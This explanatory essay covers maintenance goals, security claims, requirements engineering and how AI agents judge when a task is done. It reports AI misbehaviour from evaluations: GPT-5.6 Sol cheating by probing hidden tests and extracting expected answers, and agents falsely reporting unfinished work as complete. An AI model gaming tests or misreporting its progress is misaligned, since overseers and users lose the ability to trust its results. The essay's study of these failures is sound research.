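In reactive maintenance, an agent restores a condition after it fails, while in proactive maintenance it predicts the failure and acts beforehand. The rover's battery goal includes both. If the charge drops below 10%, the rover recharges to at least 30%, and if it predicts such a drop, it recharges to at least 60%. Both targets are well above 10%, so the rover doesn't have to recharge again almost immediately.

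The rescue robot's battery is an example of when prediction is worth the effort. The robot has 30 minutes of charge left and expects to need at least 15 minutes to reach its search area. The round trip would use all its charge, so it recharges first. A purely reactive robot would have set off because nothing was wrong yet, and it might have run out of power away from its base.

Reactive maintenance suits conditions that are easy to restore, such as a tidy desk, but works badly when a breach can't be undone or disables the means of repair. Proactive maintenance depends on how well the agent can predict breaches. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith caution that an agent's look-ahead generally won't be fully reliable or extend far into the future. If the agent misses a coming breach, it can only react afterward, and if it predicts breaches that wouldn't happen, it does unnecessary work.

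Either way, the agent starts a repair when it believes the condition is false, which may be long after the condition became false.

### Putting bounds on a maintenance goal

The simplest way to bound a maintenance goal is to set a fixed period or an event that ends it. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' scheme, the programmer adds a rule that drops the goal when *q* becomes true, which turns "always *p*" into "*p* until *q*". If nothing guarantees that *q* will happen, the goal may never end, so a date is safer.

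A deadline can also bound each repair. A caretaker might agree to replace any broken lamp within two days of a report. Each report then starts a bounded task, and residents can refute the claim that the caretaker repairs every lamp on time by pointing to a lamp that is still dark on the third day. Without the deadline, no record could refute the promise. Reports may keep coming indefinitely, so the deadline bounds each task but not the goal.

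The client can also accept some failure. Websites and other online services often have an availability target, the share of time that the service must be working. A target of 99.9% over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of failure.

Whether the service meets this goal has a definite answer. The goal fails as soon as the outages add up to more than 43.2 minutes, which could happen on the first morning. It succeeds once the service has worked for 43,156.8 minutes in total, which can't happen until the last 43.2 minutes of the period. If the service breaks at three in the morning and the engineer on call takes 20 minutes to notice and 20 more to fix it, 3.2 minutes of allowed downtime remain for the rest of the month, and the service would miss the target if it had another incident like that. Many teams treat the unused minutes as a budget and postpone risky updates when little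 of it is left.

The percentage means little without the period. Over a 365-day year, 99.9% allows 525.6 minutes of downtime, so a single six-hour outage would meet the yearly target but miss the monthly one by more than five hours. Without a period, "99.9% in the long run" is an average over an infinite time, like the average reward in a continuing task, so no finite record can confirm or refute it.

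The result also depends on how the service is measured. A program that tests the service every five minutes runs 8,640 tests in 30 days, and the target allows eight of them to fail. A four-minute outage can happen between two tests and go undetected. The target also gives a minute at three in the morning the same weight as a minute on the busiest afternoon of the year, though customers may not weigh them equally.

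### Keeping a system secure

Keeping a computer system secure is a maintenance goal, since it requires that no attacker ever gets in. Organisations pursue it through tasks that end, such as patches, penetration tests and monitoring shifts, each of which covers a different part of the goal.

A patch is a change to a program that removes a known flaw. Installing one on 400 office computers by Friday is a bounded task, and an administrator can check every machine on the list. When the job is done, those machines no longer have that flaw, but they may have others that nobody has reported, and an old laptop missing from the list may still be unpatched. Someone may also restore a computer from last year's backup and bring the flaw back, so the administrator must achieve the goal and then maintain it. Each newly reported flaw triggers another task, and a sensible contract sets a time limit for each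 one.

In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to try to break in, often for a fixed time such as two weeks. The test always ends and produces a report. If the testers get in, they have shown that the system was insecure, but if they don't, they have shown only that they couldn't get into the system as it was during those two weeks with the methods they used. An attacker may have six months and may use tricks that the testers' contract forbids, such as bribing an employee. A software update the following week may also open a new way in.

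A clean report is still evidence that a system has no exploitable flaw. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance of such a flaw, and that testers like these find a way in 70% of the time when one exists. The chance that a flaw exists and the testers miss it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that there is no flaw is 0.2. After a clean report, the probability of a flaw is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.2), or about 55%, which is lower than before but still too high for the owner to feel safe. The result depends on the 70% figure, which is hard to know because estimating undiscovered flaws is difficult.

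Monitoring covers the time that tests leave out. Analysts watch for signs of intrusion, perhaps in three eight-hour shifts a day, and each has a maintenance goal with a fixed period, which is to keep the system secure until the shift ends. A deadline settles whether a maintenance goal was met only if someone can tell at each step whether the condition holds. This is usually easy for availability, because people notice when a page doesn't load, but it is harder for security, because intruders try to hide. Even if the analyst's record shows no alerts, an attacker who got in a month ago with a stolen password may have been reading email throughout the shift. A manager can confirm from the log that the analyst dealt with every alert within 15 minutes, but not that the system was free of attackers.

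"No breach found" is a weaker claim than "secure". A breach may have gone undetected, or no competent attacker may have tried yet. And a system that nobody could have entered last month may become vulnerable next month, after someone publishes a new method of attack.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that although an observation can show that a system is insecure, no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds on Karl Popper's view that scientific theories improve as people find counterexamples to them, and argues that security claims have to develop in the same way. On this view, a successful attack is a failure, but it also shows which claim to correct.

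Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never perform a forbidden operation, whatever input it receives, which confirms an "always" statement without endless monitoring. But such a proof applies to a model of the program and its surroundings. Attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to perform a calculation, and a proof that ignores timing doesn't protect against that. Proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, and it is probably the best available answer to Herley for small, critical pieces of software, but somebody still has to check that its assumptions continue to hold.

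Tolerating some failure works well for availability but is harder to apply to break-ins. Ten minutes of downtime costs a shop roughly ten minutes of sales, but in the same time an intruder may be able to copy the whole customer database, and no repair can undo that. Purely reactive maintenance is therefore a poor strategy against break-ins, so organisations spend a good deal on preventing breaches that might never have happened.

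That spending is hard to cut back. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley explains that the asymmetry has a consequence people often overlook, that nobody can ever show a precaution is unnecessary. If a company stops requiring staff to change their passwords every month and nothing happens, a critic can reply that the attack hasn't come yet. The company therefore has a reason to add a recurring task whenever a new kind of attack appears, but it can't prove that a task is safe to remove by pointing to a year without attacks.

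## Writing down what counts as done

A company that commissions a penetration test or a new website has to write down what it is paying for. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that turns what people want from a system into statements that someone can build to and check. Most of its methods are older than today's AI agents, but agents and contractors face the same problem. Neither can tell from an instruction such as "improve the website" whether the work is good enough.

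### Refining a goal until someone is responsible for it

Goals range from strategic ones, such as a railway's "serve more passengers", to technical ones, such as "acceleration command delivered on time" (van Lamsweerde, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, 2001). Analysts find more technical goals by asking how people could achieve a goal, and more strategic ones by asking why they want it.

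You can split a goal into subgoals by asking how to achieve it. In an AND-refinement, achieving all the subgoals is enough to achieve the parent goal, while in an OR-refinement, achieving any one of the alternatives is enough. For example, one way to refine the goal that trains never collide is to require that the control software always knows roughly where each train is, that it orders a train to brake before the gap ahead gets too short, and that the train obeys. All three must hold, so this is an AND-refinement.

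The analyst keeps refining goals until each subgoal can be the responsibility of a single agent, meaning any active part of the system, such as a person, a device or a program. A subgoal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, and one assigned to an agent outside it becomes an assumption. For example, sending the brake command in time is a requirement on the control software, while working brakes are an assumption. The software can't enforce its assumptions, so the designers rely on regulations, organisational habits and the laws of physics.

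There is an exact test of whether the refinement is complete. Let *R* be the requirements, *A* the assumptions, *D* the known facts about the domain and *g* the goal. Then the goal has to follow from the other three:

$$R, A, D \models g$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true whenever everything on the left is true. *R*, *A* and *D* must also be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a requirement plays no part in the proof of any goal, nobody has given a reason for having it.

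Many goals, such as a comfortable journey, don't allow such a proof because nobody can say exactly when they are met. Requirements engineers call these softgoals, and "satisficing" a softgoal means achieving it within acceptable limits. A subgoal can contribute to a softgoal or count against it. Wider seats make the journey more comfortable but leave room for fewer passengers, so the railway has to choose between comfort and capacity.

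Softgoals are useful for comparing designs, but they don't define a point at which to stop improving the seats. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004), a follow-up paper on industrial experience, reports that several projects had goals the system could meet only partly, say in some percentage of cases, and lacked simple but precise ways of reasoning about them. A service's availability target handles such a goal by specifying both the percentage and the period.

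### The rule that requirements must be verifiable

A requirement is verifiable if a person or machine can check whether the product meets it by some finite, cost-effective process. Schesser gives this definition in lecture slides for engineering students, and Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, traces it to a 1993 standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The check has to end, and it can't cost more than the answer is worth, which rules out, for example, surveying every customer about the colour of a button.

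Meyer's *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard* quotes three of the standard's own examples of requirements that fail the rule: "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen". The standard also includes the requirement that a program shall never enter an infinite loop, which seems to be a mistake. No single procedure can determine whether every possible program meets this requirement, but programmers can often prove that the loops in a particular program end, and such a proof is a finite check.

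NASA engineers use a checklist, *How to Write a Good Requirement*, that lists unverifiable words such as "safe", "robust", "user-friendly", "maximize" and "fast". The checklist also calls for tolerances on performance figures, and for requirements that state what the product must do and leave the method to the builder. To check whether a tolerance is tighter than it needs to be, engineers ask what the worst result would be if it were two or three times as wide.

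### Making the site faster

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a developer to "make the site faster". The request contains one of NASA's forbidden words and doesn't specify which pages, which customers or how fast. The table shows five steps that turn the request into something the owner can check. The figures are invented but realistic.

| Step | Wording after the step | What it leaves out |
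|---|---|---|
| Ask why | Customers on phones see product pages sooner, because many leave before the page appears | Customers on laptops, the checkout, and people who leave because of the prices |
| Choose a measure | The time from tapping a link until the largest picture or block of text appears | Whether the page responds to taps once it has appeared |
| Set a threshold | At most 2.5 seconds in at least 75% of visits | How long customers wait in the other 25% |
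| Fix the conditions | Timed in customers' own browsers during the seven days after the release | Later weeks, and customers who give up before their browser records a time |
| Assign responsibility | The server replies within 0.5 seconds, and the first screen needs at most 300 kilobytes of data | Slow connections and old phones |

After the fourth step, the owner has a success criterion with a yes-or-no answer, available a week after the release. The fifth step turns it into requirements that the developer can check the same afternoon. Whether they are enough depends on assumptions about the customer's connection and phone. If the connection delivers 200 kilobytes a second and the phone takes half a second to draw the page, the wait is 0.5 + 300/200 + 0.5 = 2.5 seconds, which just meets the threshold. If the connection is half as fast, the data takes three seconds and the customer waits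 four, which is too long even though the developer has met both requirements. The threshold holds only if at least 75% of visits have a connection and phone as fast as in the first case.

The threshold also gives the developer a reason to stop at 2.5 seconds, although customers would prefer two. Speed is a softgoal here, and the owner has decided how much is enough.

A developer could meet the criterion in ways the owner would hate. Shrinking every photograph until it is blurry would cut the data, and so would deleting the customer reviews. The owner didn't think to forbid either.

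### Criteria for one item and for all items

Some of these omissions come up in every job, so writing down the missing criteria once saves effort. Software teams do this with a Definition of Done, which applies to everything the team produces. They keep separate acceptance criteria for each piece of work, such as the 2.5-second threshold for product pages.

The second term, the Definition of Done, comes from Scrum, a widely used way of organising software work in cycles of a month or less. The current Scrum Guide (Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland, 2020) defines it as a formal description of the quality that any addition to the product must have. A team may not release an item that falls short, or even present it at the review at the end of the cycle. The item goes back on the list of pending work. The Guide doesn't define acceptance criteria, which many teams add for themselves.

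For the shop, the Definition of Done might require that a second developer has read the code, all existing tests still pass and blind customers can use the page with a screen reader. A new product page could appear in two seconds but fail the Definition of Done because it doesn't work with a screen reader. Another could be well written and pass every existing test but fail the acceptance criterion because it takes four seconds to appear.

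Despite its name, a Definition of Done applies to each addition separately and doesn't describe a finished product.

### What fills the gaps in a contract

The two lists won't cover everything, however long they get. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise, and they regard nearly all real contracts as incomplete. One reason is that people can't foresee every situation. Describing a rare one may also take more effort than it is worth. And some things that matter to the parties can't be proved in court, such as whether a designer really tried.

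Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward a designer writes for an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When there is a vase in its path, the robot takes the shortest route and breaks the vase, because the reward depends only on boxes.

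A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would almost certainly walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to what surrounds a contract between people. A court would read a duty of reasonable care into it, and the removal trade has its own customs. The worker would expect anger from the employer and disapproval from colleagues, and probably wouldn't want to break other people's belongings anyway. Nobody has to list the vase because both sides can work out what they would have agreed about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers shouldn't expect to write a complete reward, and they want AI systems that can fill in the missing terms as people do, by drawing on the norms of the community they work in.

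Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are much more likely than that robot to know that people object to broken vases. That removes part of the difficulty, but a model that knows the unwritten terms may still ignore them. Workers who ignore them can lose a lawsuit or their reputation, and even so, companies that pay by a single number find that people exploit the gaps in it. If developers grade an AI model only on whether its code passes a set of tests, it gets the same mark however it passes them.

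### Tests that reject good work

Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence on how written criteria work for AI, because each problem comes with automatic tests of success. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each began as a report of a bug or missing feature that somebody later dealt with. The AI model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes every test without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

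OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems from this benchmark by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates, which left 500. OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. But about 82 problems were flawed, so at least 16% of the full set had a faulty criterion.

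The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. A model could solve the problem and still fail by using another name. NASA's engineers try to avoid this mistake by separating what a product must do from how it does it.

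In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, one problem came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed what they were asked to fix and still failed.

Passing also became hard to interpret, because the problems and their solutions are public. The audit found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

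OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers counted 249. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI's explanation for the recurring problems is that programmers wrote these tests to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a general standard for solving the problem.

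OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but it published the flawed examples, so anyone can look them up. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Tests that pass bad work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) examines whether maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, would accept AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks and five models. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written the code. An earlier comparison had used 18 tasks, one AI model and METR's own reviewers.

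The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided the AI models' results by it. A model whose code maintainers would merge 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than with the automatic tests.

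Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported fault, or fixed it and broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Software teams would say the changes that worked met the acceptance criteria but failed a Definition of Done that the benchmark doesn't include. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its successor Claude 4 Opus mostly produced more changes of this kind. Many of its solutions passed the tests where the older model's had failed, but maintainers still rejected them over quality.

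METR limits its conclusion because the AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and because it thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, though they would normally expect a contributor to write them.

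METR also checked for the opposite error, valid work that the tests reject, and found it in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but it covers only problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be concentrated. METR's check was small and covered three of 12 projects.

### Counting a cheat as a success

Most of the code the maintainers rejected was an honest attempt that fell short, but a model can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information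 about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

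The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its work are the same in all three rows. Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes rewards the model for something other than the task. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models, judging partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.)

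METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A rule against reading the hidden tests would help with that trick, but the next model may find another. The tests alone would have passed both the cheats and the real solutions. METR could tell them apart only because its definition of cheating took into account how the model got its result.

### Tasks defined by examples

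Drexler argues that a task can be bounded without an exact written criterion. In his report's words, "strong task focus does not require formal task specification". Machine translation illustrates this. Nobody has written a formal definition of a good translation, so developers train a system on sentences that people have already translated, have bilingual readers judge the output, and correct what users complain about. The examples and feedback define the task, and the job still ends when the system delivers the sentence. Drexler also expects that machine learning can produce models that predict what people would approve of, and that asking a person for advice will often be worthwhile.

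Drexler is right about the ending, because a client can fix the form of the result, the deadline and the budget exactly while leaving the quality to someone's judgement. A photographer who agrees to retouch 50 portraits by Friday has a bounded task, even if "natural-looking" is the only instruction about style. An AI agent working in a loop still needs something to determine when a run is over, but that is a separate difficulty. METR's results also support Drexler. Reviewers who were asked "Would you merge this?", a criterion that nobody has formalised, found defects that hundreds of exact tests had missed.

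Examples also leave gaps, because many rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the shop owner shows an AI agent ten product pages as models of good work, and each has a single photograph. The agent can't tell from these pages what to do with a product that needs a video. In that sense a set of examples is another incomplete contract, although it can convey a style that would be hard to describe in words.

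Feedback can close such gaps after they appear, but only if whoever gives it can recognise the fault. A client who reads no German can't correct a translation into German. Feedback is also inconsistent. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. A system that learns from people's approval will pick up some of these inconsistencies and may learn to produce work that looks right to a hurried reviewer.

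The method works much better for tasks that come up often. A translation service handles millions of similar sentences, most mistakes do little harm, and a correction today improves the next attempt. A company deciding whether to buy its largest rival has few comparable examples and may not learn for years whether the decision was good. It can still give an AI service a bounded task, such as delivering a report by the end of the month, but the directors will have to judge that report with few examples and little feedback to guide them.

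## How AI agents decide that they have finished

In most AI agents, the model that does the work also signals when to stop. The surrounding software then ends the agent loop and usually records the task as complete, which treats a stopping condition as if it were a success criterion.

### Signals that end the loop

| Signal | What ends the run | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No further tool call | The model replies in plain text and requests no action | The reply may be a question or a progress update |
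| A "finished" tool | The model calls a tool whose only job is to end the run | The model can call it at any time |
| A fixed phrase | The software finds an agreed phrase in the model's text | The model may leave the phrase out or write it too soon |
| A second model's judgment | Another model reads the record and rules that the work is complete | The record may leave out whatever went wrong |
| A program's check | Ordinary software inspects the result, for instance by running tests | Someone has to write the check, and it may test too little |
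| A cap | The run reaches a set number of steps or a spending limit | Reaching the cap is no evidence about the work |

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines what normally ends a run in 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates. Three rely on the software's own rules, such as the default cap of five rounds in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. The documentation of the last didn't explain how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for all agent software.

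The most common signal that an agent has finished is a reply with no tool call. This is convenient because the programmer doesn't have to define completion for each task, and many frameworks add a limit in case the model never stops calling tools. But a model also replies without a tool call when it is confused or needs to ask a question. In OpenHands, a programming agent, a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", although the software has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

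### What models report about their own progress

Relying on the model's signal is reasonable if models can tell how far they have got. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They added one instruction telling the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag showing whether it was still gathering information, was about to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task.

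A program determines the correct tag for each message from the state of the test environment, not from the agent's claims. It replays the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checks the resulting state before it reads the model's tag. The task counts as complete when the benchmark's own conditions hold, and for 20 tasks that should end with a transfer to a human, the transfer must also have happened. Before the agent changes anything, the environment looks the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so the program accepts the tag for either.

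Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks. Four nearly always left the tag out, and the other seven included it at least 93% of the time. The table shows how often four successive OpenAI models gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
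| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the scoring program rejected, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about a third of the time. The table shows both models' scores after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. Without this correction, GPT-6 Astra scores zero at every stage, and software that waited for an exactly formatted tag would have received none from it.

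GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were nearly always wrong in the middle of a task. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 30.5% in the first fifth of the middle stage to 5.1% in the last fifth. Most errors in the middle stage understated progress. Among the five models that did worst there, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags named a stage the task had already left, and 10–18% claimed completion too early.

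The newest models make a different mistake, often tagging finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the correct tag 74–100% of the time partway through a task but only 48–64% of the time once it was complete, and every wrong tag at that point named an earlier stage. If the software stopped an agent only when it reported completion, the agent could keep working after it had finished in many of these cases.

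Some of this caution may be sensible, since a good support worker might also wait for the customer to confirm that the problem is fixed. In 42 opportunities outside the transfer tasks, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer had said something like "it works now". Wang and colleagues detected these confirmations by keyword and don't claim that caution caused the wait. Claude Opus 5 gave the correct report 98.8% of the time at the end of a set of scripted tasks, so its reluctance to report completion depends on the setting.

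Wang and colleagues wrote those scripted tasks to control when a report was due. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the move, when the agent should report that work remains. Six of the seven models in the main comparison were 29 to 89 percentage points less reliable at such moments than at the end. Models often left out the report or went straight on to notify the participants. The user might be happy with that, but software that needs the report to decide what to do next would not get it.

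### How often models call unfinished work complete

In the scripted tasks, models seldom claimed completion too early until Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the next step and added a note that another system would handle that step. Although the task was just as unfinished as before, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models.

A model may have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, which would have been true. But the user's meeting would have moved without anyone telling the participants. When six models that had wrongly reported completion were asked the same question 820 more times, they gave the same answer every time.

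Wang and colleagues also compared ways of ending a run, using eight models and 576 runs for each method. One method ended a run when the model wrote a completion tag or left out a required tag. Agents using it completed 40.8% of tasks. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of those runs, while missing tags ended 22.7%. Another method ended a run when the model replied without calling a tool. Agents using it completed 53.8% of tasks, but 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

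In a further version, the software checked the state of the task and sent the agent a message to continue if work remained. Agents completed 81.1% of tasks when the message also included an instruction to use default values for missing details, and 40.8% when it didn't. The wording of the message therefore matters at least as much as who decides that the work is finished, and the methods differed in other ways too. Still, checking the task's state prevents a forgotten tag or a pause from being treated as the end of the work.

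### Stopping too early and failing to stop

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "premature termination" for when an agent stops before the task is complete and "termination miss" for when it carries on afterwards. The paper lists repeating earlier steps without a reason separately, as a "step loop". Stopping early gets more attention. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of failure drawn from 55 studies, including "Stopping Too Early", but has no entry for working past the end.

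Premature termination is worst when the agent also announces success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, such false successes accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). A program judged each task by checking the apps' databases, regardless of what the agents said. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest false-success rate, 79%. The model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion without checking it. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed completion after exploring very little.

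Having a second model judge the outcome did not reliably catch agents that wrongly claimed success. Judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work, but agents write such messages whether or not their actions succeeded. Wang and colleagues report that the judges scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when they had the correct specification. False success was about a tenth as common in the one domain where an independent simulator could verify the state.

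An agent can also test its own work and still be wrong. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software behind a research paper running. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent stopped, not because it ran out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success. The rates ranged from 42 of 47 failures for GPT-5.4-Mini to 5 of 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every time GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped and failed, it had run a meaningful check first, but it had tested the wrong thing, tested less than the benchmark's own check did, or missed a requirement of the task. In the earlier example, an agent might confirm that a program starts when the client needed it to reproduce a result.

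There is less evidence on agents that fail to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. When they correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal on average. Of their false reports of success, 65–88% came when the agent had made no progress. The study also tracks "missed closures", in which an agent reaches the goal but never reports it. These are the embodied version of a termination miss.

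An agent can stop too early or keep working after the task is complete, and reducing one mistake can increase the other. A rule that never lets an agent stop would eliminate premature endings but be useless. A fair test of a stopping method therefore has to include cases where the work is complete.

### Requiring evidence before the agent may stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, ran such a test on a method called evidence-carrying termination. The model can propose to stop, but a separate program decides whether it may. Suppose a manager asks how many more parcels the Leeds warehouse sent in March than in February. The method has four parts:

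- **The contract.** Before the run, someone writes down what a complete answer must contain. Here it is one number, obtained by subtracting February's total from March's, with one record for each month and both from Leeds. The agent can't change the contract.
- **The ledger.** As the agent works, software records each tool call as a receipt, which includes the value returned, where it came from, whether the call succeeded, and which warehouse and dates it covers. Suppose the receipts show 410 parcels for February and 455 for March.
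- **The certificate.** When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits its answer, 45, with the two receipts it relies on and the calculation it used. The certificate also carries digital fingerprints of the task and the ledger, so the agent can't reuse one from another run.
- **The check.** An ordinary program compares the certificate with the contract and the ledger, and recalculates the answer.

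The check is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. With the contract *R*, the ledger *E* and the certificate *C*, Liu writes it as

$$V(C, E, R) \in \{\text{complete}, \text{continue}\}$$

The checking program returns "complete" only if every required part of the answer passes every test. It returns "continue" if the agent cites a receipt for the Hull warehouse, which has the wrong scope, if it answers 54, which doesn't match the recalculation, or if it cites a receipt that isn't in the ledger, which leaves the evidence missing. The program also returns the reason, which the agent can use to fetch the right record or correct its sum. An error inside the checking program also produces "continue".

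In the first experiment, Liu took finished tasks and introduced a known fault into each, such as a missing part of the answer or a value that had changed after the agent retrieved it. Of 288 faulty cases set aside for the test, the new method accepted none, a stopping critic modelled on existing agent software accepted 252, and a language model that read the full record accepted 56. The language model also rejected 18 of 36 cases with no fault, while the other two methods accepted all 36.

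The margin over the critic is less impressive than it looks. The critic settled all of these cases with built-in shortcuts, without using a language model. Liu also acknowledges choosing faults that closely match what the new method checks, which favours that method. The individual checks do appear to matter. When Liu removed the recalculation, all 36 answers with an altered value got through, but removing the check for missing receipts made no difference because other checks caught those cases.

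The second experiment is more informative because the agents could act on a refusal. Each task started once from a point where the record already supported the answer and once from a point where evidence was missing but the agent could still get it. The controller in the table is the critic plus the software around it, which gives a stuck agent one chance to recover.

| Method | Stopped without support (of 66 unfinished starts) | Supported completions (of 132 runs) | Refused to stop when finished (of 66) | Decisions per run |
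|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The language model that read everything stopped too early in 27% of the unfinished cases and failed to stop in 32% of the finished ones. Evidence-carrying termination made neither error. The 95% interval for its advantage over the controller on early stopping runs from 41 to 79 percentage points. Its advantage on supported completions was only 3.8 points, with an interval that starts at zero, so the method probably didn't reduce the agents' successes but may not have added many. It also left 35 of the 132 runs without a supported answer. The method can reject a bad answer, but the agents still have to find a good one, and they had only four decisions and three extra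 tool calls.

On average, each run took 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 2.3 more seconds with the method than with the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. These increases are small, but they don't include the time people spend writing contracts. Writing a contract is easy when the answer is a total or a ranking from a database, as in Liu's six kinds of synthetic task. It would be much harder for an essay or a web page, because the method can only recalculate answers using a fixed list of operations.

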